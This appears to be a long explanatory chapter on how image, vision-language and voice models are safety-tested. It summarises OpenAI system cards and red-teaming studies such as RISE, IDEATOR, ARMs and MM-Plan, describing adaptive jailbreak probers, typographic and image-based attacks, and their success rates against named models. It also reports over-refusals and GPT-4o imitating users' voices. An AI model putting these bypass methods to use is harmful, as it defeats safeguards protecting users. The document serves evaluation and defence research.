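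For Images 2.5, OpenAI reused tests written for language models. The model received each biology or cybersecurity question with an instruction to draw an image containing its working and final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer, by the same rules as for text. This applies conversion to the output, so an image model's score can be compared with a language model's.

The scores were below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in both fields, though the company kept the biology safeguards as a precaution. The format could understate what the model knows, since the working has to fit in the image and a badly drawn digit can spoil a correct answer. It also doesn't measure how useful the model's diagrams are, though a clear diagram might help a novice more than a paragraph would. Only the April test, which used an expert and infographics, covered this.

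### Outside researchers and the limits of a fixed list

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that researchers had got past the nudity filters of OpenAI and Google. Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* on the Swiss news site watson, added that newer models were reportedly even more vulnerable. The reports were based on a study from the company White Circle. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) tested DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the developer counterpart of ChatGPT Images 2.0. It did not test Images 2.5, which was a few weeks old when the reports appeared.

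Their prober was a public version of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with its refusals removed. It improved *strategies*, general instructions for writing prompts that it could apply to new scenes, whereas FLIRT's prober improved individual prompts. Sixteen groups of strategies developed in parallel and occasionally exchanged members. The program ranked each strategy by its few best prompts, because nearly all prompts fail on a well-defended system and an average would hide the rare successes. After 2,500 pictures, the team froze the five best strategies and used them for another 1,500.

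People checked every picture behind the main results, because image judges are often wrong. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of three pictures was explicit. During the search, 5.2% of prompts succeeded against DALL·E 3, 5.7% against Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% against GPT-Image-2. With the frozen strategies, the rates were 13.3%, 9.5% and 3.3%. So prompts for nudity succeeded less often against OpenAI's newer model than against its older one, contrary to Kern's summary. For graphic violence, the success rate was higher against the newer model (19.1%) than the older one (5.4%), although the team used a different prober for the older one.

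Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried earlier methods on well-defended systems. The original ART models produced no success that people could confirm on a strictly filtered local generator. Of 2,048 prompts that the DREAM team had released, 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2. These results show how quickly a list of prompts becomes outdated. A developer who ran that list on GPT-Image-2 would have found no failures, even though about one prompt in thirty worked once the prober could adapt. The results don't show that DREAM is a poor method, because nobody retrained it for the new targets.

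The results differ from those of OpenAI's own test more in some categories than in others. The table compares the September results for Images 2.0 with those for GPT-Image-2.

| Category | OpenAI's fixed test (%) | Adaptive prober (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content (RISE: nudity) | 2.07 | 3.3 |
| Violence | 1.93 | 19.1 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 31.0 |
| Self-harm (RISE: self-injury) | 1.51 | 11.2 |

These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote their own definitions of a violation, and OpenAI permits some pictures that others would call hateful, such as a hate symbol in a history lesson. Except for nudity, the team estimated the rates from a checked sample, and only one person checked the hate sample. ChatGPT may also have safeguards that the developers' version lacks. Drawing three pictures per prompt also raises the prober's rate, but it can at most triple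 it, which would not explain the gaps in violence and hate.

A fixed test set suits OpenAI's purpose because a developer can rerun the same prompts to see whether a new version is worse than the last and what each safeguard caught. OpenAI says its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the configurations it tested. The set can't show how long a determined user would need to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, 64 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests never work and a user who finds one that does will try similar ones. The rise from 1.5% to 3.3% on GPT-Image-2 measures this learning from earlier attempts, after only 2,500 pictures.

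A developer's fixes can fall behind in the same way. *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (InternetUA, June 2026), which relays a BBC report, describes how the British security company Mindgard made small changes to a well-known prompt template and received violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT, though the request asked for neither. OpenAI added safeguards against that type of request, but Mindgard's researchers then said they had found other ways to get similar pictures. If OpenAI had added the original requests to its test set, the next version would have scored well on them, but that score would not have measured how it handled the new ones.

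## Models that read images: pictures as test questions, from 2023

To test a vision-language model, which reads pictures and answers in text, a prober has to supply pictures as well as questions.

### Test sets from 2023 and 2024

The first tests converted existing text prompts into images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of the version of GPT-4 that could read images. OpenAI turned a large collection of known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) into screenshots. Software that searches for suspicious wording can't find a prompt inside a picture, so the model itself has to recognise it. With an added refusal system, GPT-4V met OpenAI's target of refusing every request in a set of screenshots. OpenAI also reused its text tests on self-harm, violence and sexual content, replacing up to two words in each with pictures, such as a knife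 for "kill".

Both tests checked whether pictures could bypass safeguards built for text. They could not show whether the model misread the images, so outside experts looked for such errors by hand. GPT-4V merged neighbouring labels in a scientific diagram into terms that don't exist. It recognised some poisonous mushrooms but misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure. It gave the historical meaning of the Templar cross but did not mention that American hate groups had adopted it.

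*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) automated more of the work. GPT-4 wrote 1,680 questions in 13 areas that usage policies restrict, and the team made three pictures for each question, for a total of 5,040. The first was a Stable Diffusion image of the question's subject, the second showed the key phrase typed in black on white, and the third combined the two. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, had an average failure rate of 45.4% with the Stable Diffusion images and 71.5% with the typed phrases. These averages include legal, financial and health advice, where simply answering could count as a failure and the rate was above 92% with every type of picture. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 22.7% with the Stable Diffusion images to 79.4% with the typed phrases.

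In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider range of failures. Their dataset, RTVLM, has 5,200 items covering privacy, fairness and resistance to misleading input as well as harmful content. People wrote some of the questions, and GPT-4 wrote others from human examples. The pictures came from public collections, an image generator and software that makes CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. One test asks for a singer's nationality while showing the wrong country's flag. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 8.65 out of 10 when the misleading material was text and 5.27 when it was a picture, although the two tests used different questions.

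### Five ways to obtain a picture

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the recipe assistant notices almonds in a customer's photograph. The tester can get the picture in five ways, which test different things.

**Rendering text as an image.** The tester types some text, such as an ingredient list that includes almonds, and saves it as a picture. This tests whether the target treats words in a picture like typed words. The method takes little effort, and the tester knows exactly what the picture contains. A label or menu can look natural, since people do photograph them, but few people would send a single forbidden phrase in large black letters. Some developers have largely fixed this weakness. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep, a 2023 method of this kind, on two models released in 2025. FigStep succeeded on 0.6% of the paper's tasks with GPT-5,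 no more than a direct request did, but on 24.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

**Choosing an existing photograph.** The tester finds a photograph of a crowded shelf, and a prober that can see writes a question about it. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection. The pictures are real, and the method suits everyday errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. But the prober can't test a case like almond butter behind the jam unless a photograph in the collection shows it. The target may also have been trained on well-known collections.

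**Generating a picture.** The prober describes the shelf, and a diffusion model draws it by turning random noise into a picture in many small steps. The tester can request rare scenes, including ones that would be dangerous or intrusive to photograph. But nobody has checked that the picture matches the description. If the generator leaves out the jar, a judge relying on the description will mark a target wrong for correctly reporting no almonds.

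An editing model can add a jar to a real photograph and leave the rest unchanged. The tester then has two pictures that differ in one object, so if the target's answer changes, the jar is probably the cause. Most of the scene is still a real photograph, though the jar may have odd shadows. Cropping or blurring a picture doesn't require a generative model.

**Changing pixels by optimisation.** A program calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the target's answer, changes the pixels to make failure more likely, and repeats. The assistant might then mistake the almond butter for jam, even though the picture of the shelf looks unchanged to a person. This exposes weaknesses in how the target encodes images, which matter if someone attacks it deliberately. No camera would produce such a picture, so a developer can't learn much from it about which customers' photographs will cause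 errors. The calculation also usually requires access to the target's internals.

### Probers that plan their own pictures

*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues), presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025, uses MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, as the prober and Stable Diffusion 3 as the image generator. Given a harmful goal, the prober writes a question and a description for the generator to draw. The target receives only the question and the picture. The prober is then given the picture and the target's reply, writes a short analysis of what went wrong and tries again.

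Wang and colleagues ran up to seven independent attempts at each goal, with up to three rounds per attempt. The table shows the failure rate on 100 goals, with another copy of MiniGPT-4 as the target.

| Rounds per attempt | 1 attempt (%) | 3 attempts (%) | 5 attempts (%) | 7 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

With three pictures, refining one idea did about as well as trying three separate ideas (68% and 64%). With more pictures, trying separate ideas did slightly better. Seven separate ideas reached 85%, while three ideas with three rounds each reached 80%, despite using up to nine pictures. A prober that only refines its first idea may therefore miss failures that a different idea would find.

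The 94% success rate equalled that of the best pixel-optimisation method in the comparison, which needed access to the target's internals. But MiniGPT-4 was a weak target that gave harmful answers to 35% of the goals without any attack. The team later used IDEATOR to build a set of 3,654 probes and ran the harder part on 11 models in February 2025. GPT-4o failed on 46.3% of these harder probes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19.7%. GPT-4o mini, which the team had used to select them, had the highest failure rate, at 72.2%.

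IDEATOR starts afresh with each goal, but the prober in *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a memory. ARMs, which first appeared in 2025, is an agent built on GPT-4o that chooses among 17 strategies, each packaged as a separate tool. The strategies range from pictures of text to conversations that escalate over several turns. The agent can apply one strategy to the result of another, and it can take up to 30 steps per task. It can work from a specific request or from a written rule, such as a section of the EU's AI Act. When given a rule, it first invents violations to try.

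The memory is a grid with a place for each combination of risk category and strategy, and each place holds only its highest-scoring attempt. This stops one successful trick from filling the memory. The agent also ignores the memory at random, with a probability on task $i$ of

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\min} + (\epsilon_{\max} - \epsilon_{\min})\, e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

With the team's settings (0.1, 1 and $\lambda = 1$), that probability is 100% on the first task, 43% on the second and 12% by the fifth. When the agent consulted the memory, three past examples worked best. In one test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 95.2% with three examples, 89.4% with none and 85.6% with seven.

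On the same test, Chen and colleagues tried every strategy on every request and kept the best result. This scored 84.0%, so choosing the right strategy does not fully explain the agent's 95.2%. The agent could also combine strategies and respond to feedback, though it had more steps. On Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, ARMs scored 93.3% and FigStep 1.7%. These percentages are average scores from a judge that gives partial credit, not the share of attempts that fully succeeded.

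The team used ARMs to produce 30,000 probes in 51 risk categories, mostly as training material, and reserved 1,020 for comparing models. An older attack that shuffles pictures and text scored 67.7% against InternVL3-38B, an open model, before it was trained on this material and zero afterward. The score for ARMs fell only from 98.5% to 69.6%, so a developer who retested with just the older attack would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

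Many of these strategies use the picture to hide a request that could have been typed. Zhang and colleagues call such a picture a wrapper and look instead for native probes, where the harm depends on the picture itself. An example is an innocent-sounding question about a technical drawing, where the danger lies in how the parts connect. Under their test, the harmful goal must be impossible to achieve with the text alone, however reworded, but achievable when a capable model sees the picture. It must also be impossible to achieve when a written description of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) replaces the picture.

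The team collected 440 such tasks using real schematics, floor plans and similar images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers when the pictures were removed. This is weak evidence that the pictures were necessary, because the model may have just refused. Three people independently agreed on 96 of 100 sampled tasks, which is better evidence.

The team's prober, MM-Plan, is a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that plans a whole conversation in advance. The plan sets out what to type at each turn and whether to crop, mask or blur the picture. During training, the prober writes four plans for each task, a program carries them out and a judge scores the conversations. Reinforcement learning then makes the better plans more likely. The reward is

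$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{valid}} \left( r_{\text{success}} + r_{\text{progress}} - 0.1\, r_{\text{turns}} - 0.5\, r_{\text{drift}} \right)$$

The first factor is zero if the program can't read the plan. The success and progress scores run from 0 to 1. The turns term is the share of the allowed turns used, and the drift term is 1 if the goal is abandoned during the conversation. Partial credit was essential because complete successes were rare. With a yes-or-no reward, the trained prober succeeded on 10.3% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9.7% for the untrained one. With the full reward, the trained prober succeeded on 46.3%.

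The table gives the results on 320 test tasks for the commercial models, with the date of the version tested.

| Target | Direct request (%) | FigStep (%) | MM-Plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 4.7 | 13.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 5.0 | 6.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 9.7 | 11.3 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 8.4 | 24.4 | 46.3 |

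Training MM-Plan needed only 80 tasks and cost about $30 for a leading commercial target. By default, MM-Plan also rendered its final question as an image of text, which complicates the comparison between kinds of picture, though the team reports similar results without that step. When the team removed the cropping, masking and blurring, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 27.5 percentage points.

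All these target models have since had successors, and the percentages don't apply to the newer models. In September 2026, Shi, Lyu and colleagues tested 17 models in *MME-Safety*, using a fixed set of test questions rather than an adaptive prober. The set includes labels for how well the picture and the text each conceal the harm. They concluded that multimodal systems still urgently needed better safety training.

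### AuditDM: looking for disagreement

Automated probers can also search for failures other than forbidden content. *DeepBias* (2026) adapts its probes to find social biases. AuditDM, which Liu, Mao and colleagues developed at Google and Johns Hopkins University (*Differences That Matter*, 2025), searches for ordinary mistakes. In an example from Liu and colleagues' slides for the 2026 CVPR conference, AuditDM's question is what connects a motorcycle to an aircraft. Two models output "ladder" and a third outputs "air".

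The prober, which the team calls the auditor, is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The auditor receives a photograph.
2. It writes a question about the photograph, a caption with small changes from which the image generator FLUX draws a new picture, or an instruction for an editing model to alter the original.
3. The target and a group of reference models answer the resulting question about the resulting picture.
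4. A judge compares the answers and gives 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the answer the reference models agree on, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Reinforcement learning makes probes that scored 1 more likely.

For a question $Q$ and picture $I$, the training signal is

$$s(Q, I) = D\big(M_{\text{target}}(Q, I),\, M_{\text{reference}}(Q, I)\big)$$

where $D$ is the judge's 0 or 1. The program compares each probe with the others in its group:

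$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{s_k - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two probes in a group of eight cause disagreement, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Those two receive about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight cause disagreement, or none does, every value is zero and the group teaches the auditor nothing.

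Nobody has to label the new pictures, because the judge compares the models' answers with one another, not with the scene. The team assumes that a question probably has an answer if the reference models agree, and that the target is rarely right when all of them are wrong. The method therefore can't find mistakes that every model makes. If the target and the reference models all overlook the almond butter, there is no disagreement to reward. The judge also marks the target wrong when only the target notices the almond butter.

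Liu and colleagues trained the auditor for 1,000 steps on up to 256,000 images. They then had it write 20,000 probes for the 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2, a Google model from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the correct answers, and people settled the cases where those two models disagreed. PaliGemma 2 was wrong on 91.1% of the probes. The figure was 21.4% when the auditor had no training and only an instruction to write difficult probes.

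The team also checked by hand 1,000 probes on which the target and the reference models disagreed. The target had made a real mistake in 81.3% of them. Both answers were defensible in 11.5%, and in 7.2% nobody could have answered the question from the picture. The 91.1% figure comes from a different set of correct answers, so it can't simply be multiplied by 81.3%. Still, some of the failures it counts may also be due to faulty questions.

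The smaller version of PaliGemma 2 was weaker than the 28-billion-parameter version at reading clocks, comparing sizes and answering questions that needed general knowledge. The larger version was worse at counting and recognising colours, and more often described things that weren't there. An average score doesn't show these differences, but they could reasonably lead a developer who needs to count stock on shelves to choose the smaller model. Editing a picture to change an object that had nothing to do with the question could also make the larger model answer wrongly while the smaller one still answered correctly.

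Developers can train a model on the failures found this way. After two rounds of training on the auditor's probes, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose from 67.6 to 75.0. Training on the same photographs with ordinary questions raised it only to 69.6, so most of the gain came from the choice of probes. Training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 high-end processors, and generating the data took another 63 hours.

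In a separate experiment, the team compared the kinds of probe by training the smaller PaliGemma 2 on each and measuring three skills. "Fell" means performance dropped as the team added more material of that kind.

| Training material added | Questions about photographs | Locating objects | Questions about diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| New questions | 68.5 | fell | 78.2 |
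| Newly generated pictures | 66.9 | fell | fell |
| Edited pictures | 67.2 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Best combination | 69.8 | 74.6 | 79.4 |

New questions helped most with photographs and diagrams. Newly generated pictures exposed a wider range of weaknesses than edited ones but were less useful for training, perhaps because they contained the generator's quirks. They were harmful for diagrams, which the generator could not draw accurately. Edited pictures worked best for locating objects because the team kept only edits that left the object in place.

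### Measuring variety in a picture and a question

A probe that pairs a picture with a question can vary in either part. A test set might ask the same question about nuts for a thousand different shelves, or ask a thousand questions about one shelf. Each set lacks variety in one part, and a single diversity score may not show which.

Chen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. The distance between probes $x$ and $y$ is

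$$d(x,y) = 1 - \cos\big(\text{CLIP}(x), \text{CLIP}(y)\big)$$

This improves on comparing pixels, because two photographs of the same jar should count as similar. ARMs averaged 0.423 and FigStep, whose pictures all follow one layout, averaged 0.205. CLIP measures what a probe looks like or is about, not which weakness it exposes, so moving the jar from a kitchen to a beach would raise the score even if the assistant failed for the same reason in both places.

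Jain and colleagues built variety into the prober's reward. Their photographs were fixed, so they needed to compare only the questions:

$$R = \lambda_1\, (\delta_{\text{meaning}} + \delta_{\text{wording}})\, V (1 - C) - \lambda_2 (1 - V)$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and $C$ is 1 if the target answers correctly, so the prober gets a positive reward only for valid questions that the target gets wrong. The meaning term falls when a question resembles one that already caused a failure on the same photograph. The wording term falls each time the prober reuses an opening such as "How many". The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the reward for failures against the penalty for invalid questions.

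They also asked a model which skills each question required, such as counting or judging viewpoint, and grouped the answers into a common list. The number of skills comes closer to measuring coverage than the number of words does. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from 2025, was both prober and target. Before the prober was trained, the target failed on 32.2% of the valid questions, which covered 109 skills. Training the prober on questions from existing test sets raised the failure rate to 37.0% but reduced the number of skills to 99. As in the 2022 text experiments, the prober that caused failures more often also asked a narrower range of questions.

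The choice of pictures needs a similar balance. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a project to improve a small model that runs on users' own devices, draws pictures from source $s$ with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{0.35}{|S|} + 0.65\, \hat{r}_s$$

where $|S|$ is the number of sources and $\hat{r}_s$ is the target's failure rate on that source so far. With ten sources, one failing 40% of the time and the rest 10%, the program would draw about a quarter of its pictures from the worst. It would still visit the others regularly. The search began with a list of weaknesses that the researchers suspected. It ended up rewriting every entry and found failures in categories that the list had left out, including refusals and nonsensical arithmetic.

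### Refusals and realism

A prober may refuse to help look for harmful behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to plan conversations for their 320 test tasks, GPT-5 refused every time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly every time. ARMs could use the older GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues built the harder part of their test set with Gemini after turning off its safety settings. Otherwise, testers need open models, which may be less capable. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a prober's willingness and its ability.

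Those counts concern models that write plans. *MM-SafetyBench*, IDEATOR and AuditDM all used open generators to make their pictures, so the filters of commercial image services did not affect them. Such filters could distort a test because they may block most prompts in some categories and few in others, as with ChatGPT Images 2.5. Testers who used a commercial service would need to report refusals by category. Capability tests rarely have this problem because filters are unlikely to block pictures of ordinary objects such as ladders or jars.

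It is harder to tell whether synthetic pictures resemble what users send, because developers rarely publish users' photographs. OpenAI's 2023 card gives some idea of what people wanted. In a sample of prompts from an early trial, 20% asked for a general explanation or description of a picture. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people, had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester reported that the model had confidently read out a menu item that wasn't there. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool to check ingredient lists for allergens.

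Menus and ingredient lists contain a lot of small print, which AuditDM's generator drew badly. Newer generators handle text better, but a clean, well-lit synthetic label is still easier to read than a creased packet photographed at an angle. When Liu and colleagues compared the two sizes of PaliGemma 2, they used only original photographs so that the style of generated pictures could not affect the result. Developers could also edit photographs from consenting users, which would preserve the bad lighting and awkward angles but limit the tests to scenes close to those users had already sent.

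## Voice models: spoken test questions, from 2024

The first voice version of ChatGPT chained three models together. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model replied in text, and a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls this a cascaded system and notes that information could get lost between the models. But the design was convenient for testers because the language model received only text, so text tests could expose most of its possible errors.

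GPT-4o, released in 2024, takes in and produces sound using a single neural network. It responds in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. An accent, a sob or a barking dog can now affect the answer, and the answer has its own tone of voice. Testers needed a way to test these new inputs and outputs, and they started with the tests they already had.

### Text tests read aloud

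OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company converted its text tests to speech:

1. Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech synthesiser, reads a text probe aloud.
2. GPT-4o receives the recording and answers in speech.
3. The classifier that OpenAI already used for text tests scores a transcript of the answer.

This let OpenAI reuse its existing datasets and scoring software. The table compares the results with those of the original text tests.

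| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refusing | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Unsafe answers rose from 5% with text to 7% with speech, while over-refusals fell from 19% to 18%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful text requests had carried over to speech. The scores support that conclusion for text questions read clearly by a synthesiser, but for little else.

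OpenAI also checked whether the speaker's voice mattered. It used Voice Engine to read the questions in 27 English voices, based on samples from men and women in many countries, and compared the results with those from three of its own preset voices. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices on four tests of knowledge and common sense, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a set of safety conversations, OpenAI found no variation in the model's behavior between voices.

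Voice Engine read the questions aloud in English, imitating the voices of 27 speakers. Its speech is fluent, without the false starts of someone thinking while talking. The test therefore covers accent and pitch, as far as the synthesiser reproduces them, but not the way people with those accents phrase a request.

### What the synthesiser and the transcript leave out

OpenAI acknowledged three limits of this method, and they affect different steps.

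Synthesisers read equations, computer code and text that depends on its layout badly. OpenAI left out or rewrote such material, since people are unlikely to say it to a voice assistant anyway. Synthesisers can also misread ordinary text. If one misreads "½ tsp" in a question to the recipe assistant, a wrong answer about quantities is not the assistant's fault. A tester can catch some of these errors by running each clip through speech recognition and comparing the transcript with the original text, though speech recognition also makes mistakes.

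Synthetic speech may also differ from what users send. OpenAI says the converted tests might miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time). Its testers had seen signs that GPT-4o's safety training held up less well with poor recordings, background noise and echoes. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no figures, but it suggests that the score of 0.93 came from conditions that favoured the model.

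Finally, the model can produce sounds that a transcript does not record, such as background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. This also limited some of GPT-4o's safeguards. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative or harmful than the same content in writing. Its filter checked a transcript of the user's request, which would show that someone asked for an erotic story but not that the model read an innocent one in a suggestive voice.

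### A classifier that listens

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A customer who asked the recipe assistant how to make a cake might have heard the answer in what sounded like their own voice. A judge reading only the transcript could not have detected this failure, because the words would all have been correct.

OpenAI therefore built a separate classifier that works on the sound. While GPT-4o is speaking, the classifier compares its voice with the preset one and cuts off the answer if they don't match. The test clips included other preset voices, clips of GPT-4o copying a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. In English the classifier had a *recall* of 1.0, meaning it caught every real deviation, and a *precision* of 0.96, meaning 96% of its alarms were correct. In other languages the recall was the same and the precision was 0.95.

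Precision depends on how common the failure is among the clips. If half the test clips contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier raised a false alarm on about 4% of normal clips. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice in real use, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI accepted some over-refusal of this kind and said the system cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

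This was an unusually easy case for an audio judge because the correct voice was known in advance, and the classifier could compare the answer with it. No such reference recording exists for judging whether a tone is mocking or flirtatious.

### When the right answer depends on the speaker

Some of OpenAI's other tests in 2024 came close to native probes. For example, GPT-4o should not identify people by their voices, but it may identify a speaker from what they say. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", GPT-4o should recognise Abraham Lincoln's words. If a celebrity reads out a random sentence, it should decline to name the celebrity. The second test needs audio, because a transcript would leave out the voice that GPT-4o might identify.

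Training raised the share of correct refusals on this test from 0.83 to 0.98. The share of acceptable requests that GPT-4o answered rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so it still wrongly refused about one in six.

OpenAI also tested what GPT-4o would infer about a speaker from a recording. The model should refuse to guess intelligence or religion, because the sound can't establish either. It may describe an accent if it hedges, for instance by saying that the speaker sounds British. GPT-4o handled 84% of these requests correctly, up from 60% for an early version.

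To automate such tests, a prober would have to choose the voice as well as the words. It could write a line for the synthesiser along with directions, such as "an elderly man, out of breath, with a smoke alarm in the background". As with generated pictures, the audio may not match the directions. If the voice sounded calm and healthy, a judge could mark the target wrong for missing signs of an emergency that the audio did not contain.

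### More than 100 people

OpenAI relied on people to look for failures it had not thought of. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked with GPT-4o from March to June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, in single spoken or written exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, also with images and longer conversations |
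| 3 | 65 | Candidate versions that could also produce images |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, with live audio and video |

Testers did not use the product as customers would, in real time on a phone, until the last phase. This matters because a phone's microphone and the room change the audio the model receives.

OpenAI turned the testers' conversations into automatic, scored evaluations, used some of them as a basis for synthetic training data, and replayed others in a range of voices.

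People also noticed problems with how GPT-4o spoke. Some got it to repeat false information and conspiracy theories, a known weakness in text, and worried that an emotional or emphatic voice would make the claims more convincing. Others heard it speak foreign languages with a non-native accent. A transcript would show the false claims but not the emphasis or accent.

OpenAI tested the concern about persuasion in an experiment with more than 3,800 people in the United States. Some listened to a political audio clip and others held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a person providing the voice. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as the human ones. A week later, almost none of either effect remained. These results don't isolate the effect of GPT-4o's voice, which would require a third group to read the same words.

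### From 1,000 questions to 162,000 clips

Conversion makes it easy to produce a huge number of clips, which can give a false impression of coverage. Suppose the makers of the recipe assistant have 1,000 text probes. They want to hear each one in 27 voices, with three levels of kitchen noise and in two tones of voice, calm and irritated:

$$1{,}000 \times 27 \times 3 \times 2 = 162{,}000$$

At ten seconds each, the 162,000 clips come to 450 hours of audio, not counting the assistant's answers. But they contain only 1,000 different questions, so they can't test any topic that those questions leave out.

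The makers could save money by giving each question a single random combination of voice, noise and tone. That takes only 1,000 clips, but each voice reads only about 37 questions, and each of the 162 combinations gets about six. If the assistant fails on 5% of questions regardless of the voice, a typical voice will have about two failures. About one of the 27 voices will have five or more by chance alone, and the makers might wrongly conclude that the assistant handles that accent badly.

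The small test is better used to identify voices that the model may handle badly. The makers could then run all 1,000 questions in one such voice and in one other, with the same noise and tone, and compare the answers question by question. This needs 2,000 more clips and would show much more clearly whether the model has trouble with that accent. It would still miss a weakness that appears only when, for example, a particular accent is combined with loud noise and an irritated tone, which the full set of 162,000 clips could find.

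### GPT-Live: real recordings and synthetic ones

By July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. That month OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode, making GPT-Live-1 the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini the default for everyone else. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two new sets of "voice-native" tests.

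One set comes from users who agreed to share their voice conversations. After removing personal details, OpenAI transcribes the audio, generates the new model's response and evaluates it. It is unclear from the description whether the model receives the recording or only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test covers what people really say to a voice assistant but not how they sound.

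For the other set, OpenAI generates text from its safety policies, aiming at difficult and rare cases, and converts it to speech, so the model definitely receives audio. The method is still text-to-speech conversion, as in 2024, but the questions are better chosen. OpenAI doesn't specify for either set whether the judge receives the model's response as audio or text.

The table shows the share of acceptable responses from the larger model and its predecessor.

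| Topic | Real users: Advanced Voice Mode | Real users: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
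| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

On the six topics that appear in both sets, the average score rose by 22 points on synthetic prompts but by only four on prompts from real users. The difference is partly because the old model had more room to improve on the synthetic prompts. But GPT-Live-1 also eliminated a larger share of the failures on synthetic prompts, about four-fifths compared with just over a third on real ones. A developer who had only the synthetic test would have expected a much bigger improvement than occurred on real users' prompts.

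OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, often run longer and include persistent attempts to steer the model. OpenAI regards the two tests as complementary and warns that neither measures how often failures happen in ordinary use.

The comparison with the old model also calls for some caution. OpenAI built the real-user test around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses. Any other model would tend to score better on such a test, even if it were no safer overall, because it may have different weaknesses.

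### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance means an unhealthy dependence on the assistant for company or comfort. In this category, GPT-Live-1 did better than its predecessor on the synthetic prompts but worse on those from real users. The smaller model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.89 on the synthetic prompts and stayed at 0.78 on those from real users.

OpenAI notes that GPT-Live-1's drop was not statistically significant. If the two models' responses were independent samples, a drop of this size would need about 270 prompts per model to be significant, so a smaller test could easily have missed a real one. The drop is also notable because the choice of prompts should have favoured the new model.

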